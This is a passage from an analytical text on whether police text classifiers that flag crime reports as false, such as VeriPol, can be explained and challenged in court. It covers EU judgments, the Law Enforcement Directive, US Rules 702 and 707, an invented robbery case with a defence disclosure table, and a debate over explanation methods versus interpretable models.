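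The court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a particular passenger. Staff could not then review matches properly, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court. If a passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

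The ban itself applies to few police text classifiers. It rests on a phrase in the passenger directive and concerns systems that change themselves. Developers normally train a text classifier, whether it is VeriPol or a large neural network, then fix its parameters and change them only when they retrain it.

The Court's reasoning about opacity goes further than the wording of the ban, because fixing a neural network's parameters does not make it easier to understand. The right to an effective remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which national police must respect when they process data under EU law. A defence lawyer could therefore rely on the Court's reasoning, while a prosecutor could point to the ban's narrow wording. The lawyer's argument is serious, but it would extend the judgment to systems the Court did not consider.

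### The credit-score judgment

The EU Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

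The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

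By this standard, sending a complainant VeriPol's list of about 130 weights would be a poor explanation. Telling her that her report scored 60% and would have scored 46% without its four negations comes much closer to meeting it. Unlike Shapley values, the deletion method produces such statements directly.

The judgment does not bind the police when they investigate crimes, because the GDPR excludes that work. The judgment could apply to an insurer whose software automatically rejects a claim for the same stolen phone. Courts may also look to it when they interpret "clear and meaningful" in Article 86, although the GDPR uses different words.

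### The data-protection directive for law enforcement

Police processing of personal data falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless the law authorises them with safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. A recital adds that the person affected should be able to obtain an explanation, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves.

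Nearly every system in this field falls outside Article 11 if "solely" has its ordinary meaning, because an officer reads the report. The Court was stricter about credit scores in case C-634/21, where it treated the score itself as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Zocholl and colleagues cite the case as confirming that a suggestion with minimal human input counts as automated decision-making. If courts read the directive the same way, whether Article 11 applies would depend on how heavily officers rely on the system. Gimeno Beviá (2023), in *Instrumentos actuales de policía y justicia predictiva en el proceso penal español*, expects officers to follow VeriPol in most cases but cites no data. In the Dutch experiments, officers followed advice that matched their own judgement, which suggests that they rely less on the system than he expects.

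The directive also lets people ask what data the police hold about them. Unlike the GDPR, it does not mention the logic of automated decisions, and national law can limit access to protect an investigation. In that case, the person can ask the supervisory authority to check whether the processing was lawful. This gives the person some control, but a defendant can't use the authority's reply to cross-examine a witness.

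### What a court asks of an expert method

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The first five rows of this table show the factors for judging reliability that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993).

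| What the court asks | What a word-score display supplies |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Nothing about tests of the classifier |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Nothing, since a wrong flag can have the same highlights as a right one |
| Do standards control its operation? | Rarely even the baseline and other settings |
| Has it been through peer review? | At most, articles about the scoring method in general |
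| Do specialists generally accept it? | Nothing about the classifier, and specialists disagree about the scoring methods |
| Did someone apply it reliably in this case? | A partial answer, since the scores may expose a shortcut |
| Can the other side challenge it? | Words to ask about, but no means of checking them |

The display helps most in checking how the classifier was applied to one case, and it is more useful for attacking a flag than for defending it. The defence can raise a specific objection if the top-scoring words come from a police form, but sensible-looking words don't give the prosecution an error rate. Even an authorship expert who reports a likelihood ratio needs evidence that such ratios are accurate.

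An expert who testifies that "the program flagged this report because of 'insurance'" is relying on two methods, the classifier and the technique that scored the report's words, and both need to be reliable. A linear classifier's word scores come from simple arithmetic that the defence can repeat. For a neural classifier, the expert would have to defend LIME or SHAP, and nobody can calculate an ordinary error rate for either method on real reports because the correct explanation is unknown.

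In 1998, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected polygraph tests as completely unsuitable evidence. A year later it set standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness's account is credible. They must start by assuming that the account is untrue, test other explanations for it against the facts, and set out their reasoning so that the court can follow it. A text classifier does not test other explanations. If a report is short because the officer was in a hurry, the classifier scores it without considering that reason, and word scores show at most that length mattered.

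### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not cover a program's output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the federal judiciary's drafting body, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 tests to such output.

Under the draft of May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. An accompanying note tells judges to consider, among other things:

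- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

The note also says that a court should usually find a system's reliability unproven if nobody can explain its results, but an expert can overcome this problem by describing the system's training and showing that its error rate is low. An opaque classifier could therefore be admissible without word scores if it is well tested, but word scores alone would not be enough. This priority is sensible because a jury, like VeriPol's users, needs error rates more than word scores.

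The proposal may never become law. The committee voted 8–1 to publish an earlier version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In public comments, some lawyers saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already presenting AI output without experts. In May 2026, the committee chose further study over a second round of comments, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

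*Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts invited by the committee struggled in October to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider effort to write AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on AI.

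### From a flag to a charge

Suppose a courier reports that two men pushed him off his bicycle and took his phone and the day's cash. A neural classifier gives the report a 0.83 probability of being false. The force's threshold is 0.80, so an investigator sees a flag, with the words "behind" and "insurance" highlighted. She calls the courier back. In the second interview he gives a different time for the robbery, and phone records show that the phone was still connected to the network an hour after either time. A prosecutor charges him with making a false report. The case file contains the two statements and the phone records but does not mention the flag.

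The flag may still affect whether the interview was lawful. Gimeno Beviá objects that VeriPol turns a victim into the presumed perpetrator of another crime. EU law gives suspects the right to a lawyer, including people who become suspects while the police are questioning them as witnesses. If the investigator suspected the courier because of the flag but questioned him as a victim, his lawyer can argue that he should have had a suspect's rights from the start. The time she opened the flag would then be important evidence, however accurate the classifier is.

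The flag should not affect the decision to charge. Calder and colleagues explain that prosecutors in England and Wales must first decide whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. A note of "83% likely to be false" in the file could still make a weak case look stronger. The figure is particularly misleading if the classifier was trained on data in which half the reports were false.

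If the prosecution offered the 0.83 at trial, the questions in the table above would apply. If it does not, the rules on expert evidence do not apply to the flag, and the court considers only the statements and the phone records. Calder and colleagues point to a further problem in English magistrates' courts. These courts have no jury, so magistrates who rule evidence inadmissible must then disregard it themselves, although it may already have influenced them.

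### What the defence would need

The courier's lawyer would need more than the highlighted words to challenge the flag. The table lists what the lawyer could request and what each item might reveal in this invented case.

| Item | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Text as processed | The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it never received the last paragraph, which names a witness |
| Model version | The force has since retrained the classifier, and the new version gives 0.71 |
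| Threshold | The force had lowered it from 0.90 to 0.80 a month earlier |
| Error rates | In a test on closed cases, 60 of the 90 reports that scored above 0.80 were true |
| Explanation settings | The highlights came from a single run of LIME, and a second run replaces "insurance" with "cash" |
| Rerun | With the last paragraph in place of the opening formalities, the original version gives 0.52 |
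| Access log | The investigator opened the flag before she read the report |

DistilBERT and many similar models accept at most 512 tokens. No highlighting would reveal this limit, because a method can only score words that the program received. If the classifier is a large language model, the lawyer also needs the written instruction, or prompt, since different wording can change the label. A proposal for civil courts in Ontario would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

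Rerunning the classifier to check a flag requires the exact version that produced it. If the force has overwritten that version, a new score of 0.71 doesn't show that the old score was wrong. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but many criminal cases last longer. A lawyer should therefore ask the force early to preserve the logs and the model.

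Courts have not always accepted the argument that the defence does not need these details because the flag was only a lead. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police found a suspect through facial recognition, and witnesses then picked him out from photographs. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software and the search, including error rates. In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a driver accused of speeding was in principle entitled to measurement data that the authorities held outside the case file. Defendants must ask in time, specify what they want and show why it is relevant.

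Neither case concerned a text classifier, but both support the view that defendants may examine the machine that started or supported the case against them. Under the amended AI Act, public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. Defendants cannot make such a request, but the documentation could expose a fault that affects many people.

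Even complete disclosure might not end the case against the courier. The rerun and the error rates show that the flag was a poor reason to suspect him, but no general rule excludes evidence just because police found it by following a poor lead. He would still have to explain the two times and the phone records. A thief who left the phone switched on would explain the phone records.

### Europol's position and the case against opaque models

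Zocholl and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab consider explanation methods the most promising means available, although none is guaranteed to reflect a model fully. They call disagreement between methods the major obstacle to using them in practice. But they think not using the methods is riskier than exploring them, because unexplained outputs already influence more and more decisions.

They add that explanations are most valuable to people whom a system wrongly flags, so greater accuracy reduces the need for them. Greater accuracy does reduce the number of people who need an explanation, but one still has to be available in every case, because nobody knows in advance which flags are wrong, and a guilty defendant is also entitled to a lawful interview and a fair trial.

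In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that police and courts do not have to accept opaque models. She reasons that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She would not allow an opaque model in a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well, which she says is often the case when the input features are meaningful.

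Zocholl and colleagues reply in effect that interpretable models lack accuracy on complex tasks, and that the trade-off depends on the case. For detecting lies in text, the known loss of accuracy is small. An interpretable model would make about 35 more errors per 1,000 statements than a neural model if the average gap in the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues holds, but the defence could check its reasons with a calculator. A court that cannot verify the neural model's reasons has little cause to prefer that model for so small a gain in accuracy.

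Varona raises a different objection to strict demands on software: many police practices, such as stop and search, are not very transparent either. He would not hold artificial intelligence to a standard that nobody applies to people. But he also insists that the authorities disclose the algorithm, theory and data behind any tool in public use. Unlike a neural network, an officer can testify in court and answer a lawyer's questions about a hunch.

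Anyone could read VeriPol's weights, but interpretability alone would not have justified its use, and the Spanish ministry itself eventually denied its validity in court. Some uses of a neural classifier may be justified even if it is opaque. When the Dutch threat model finds the message "he goes to sleep tonight", investigators and judges can read the message, and the defence can dispute its meaning without knowing how the program found it. A classifier that labels a robbery report false produces no such evidence of a lie.
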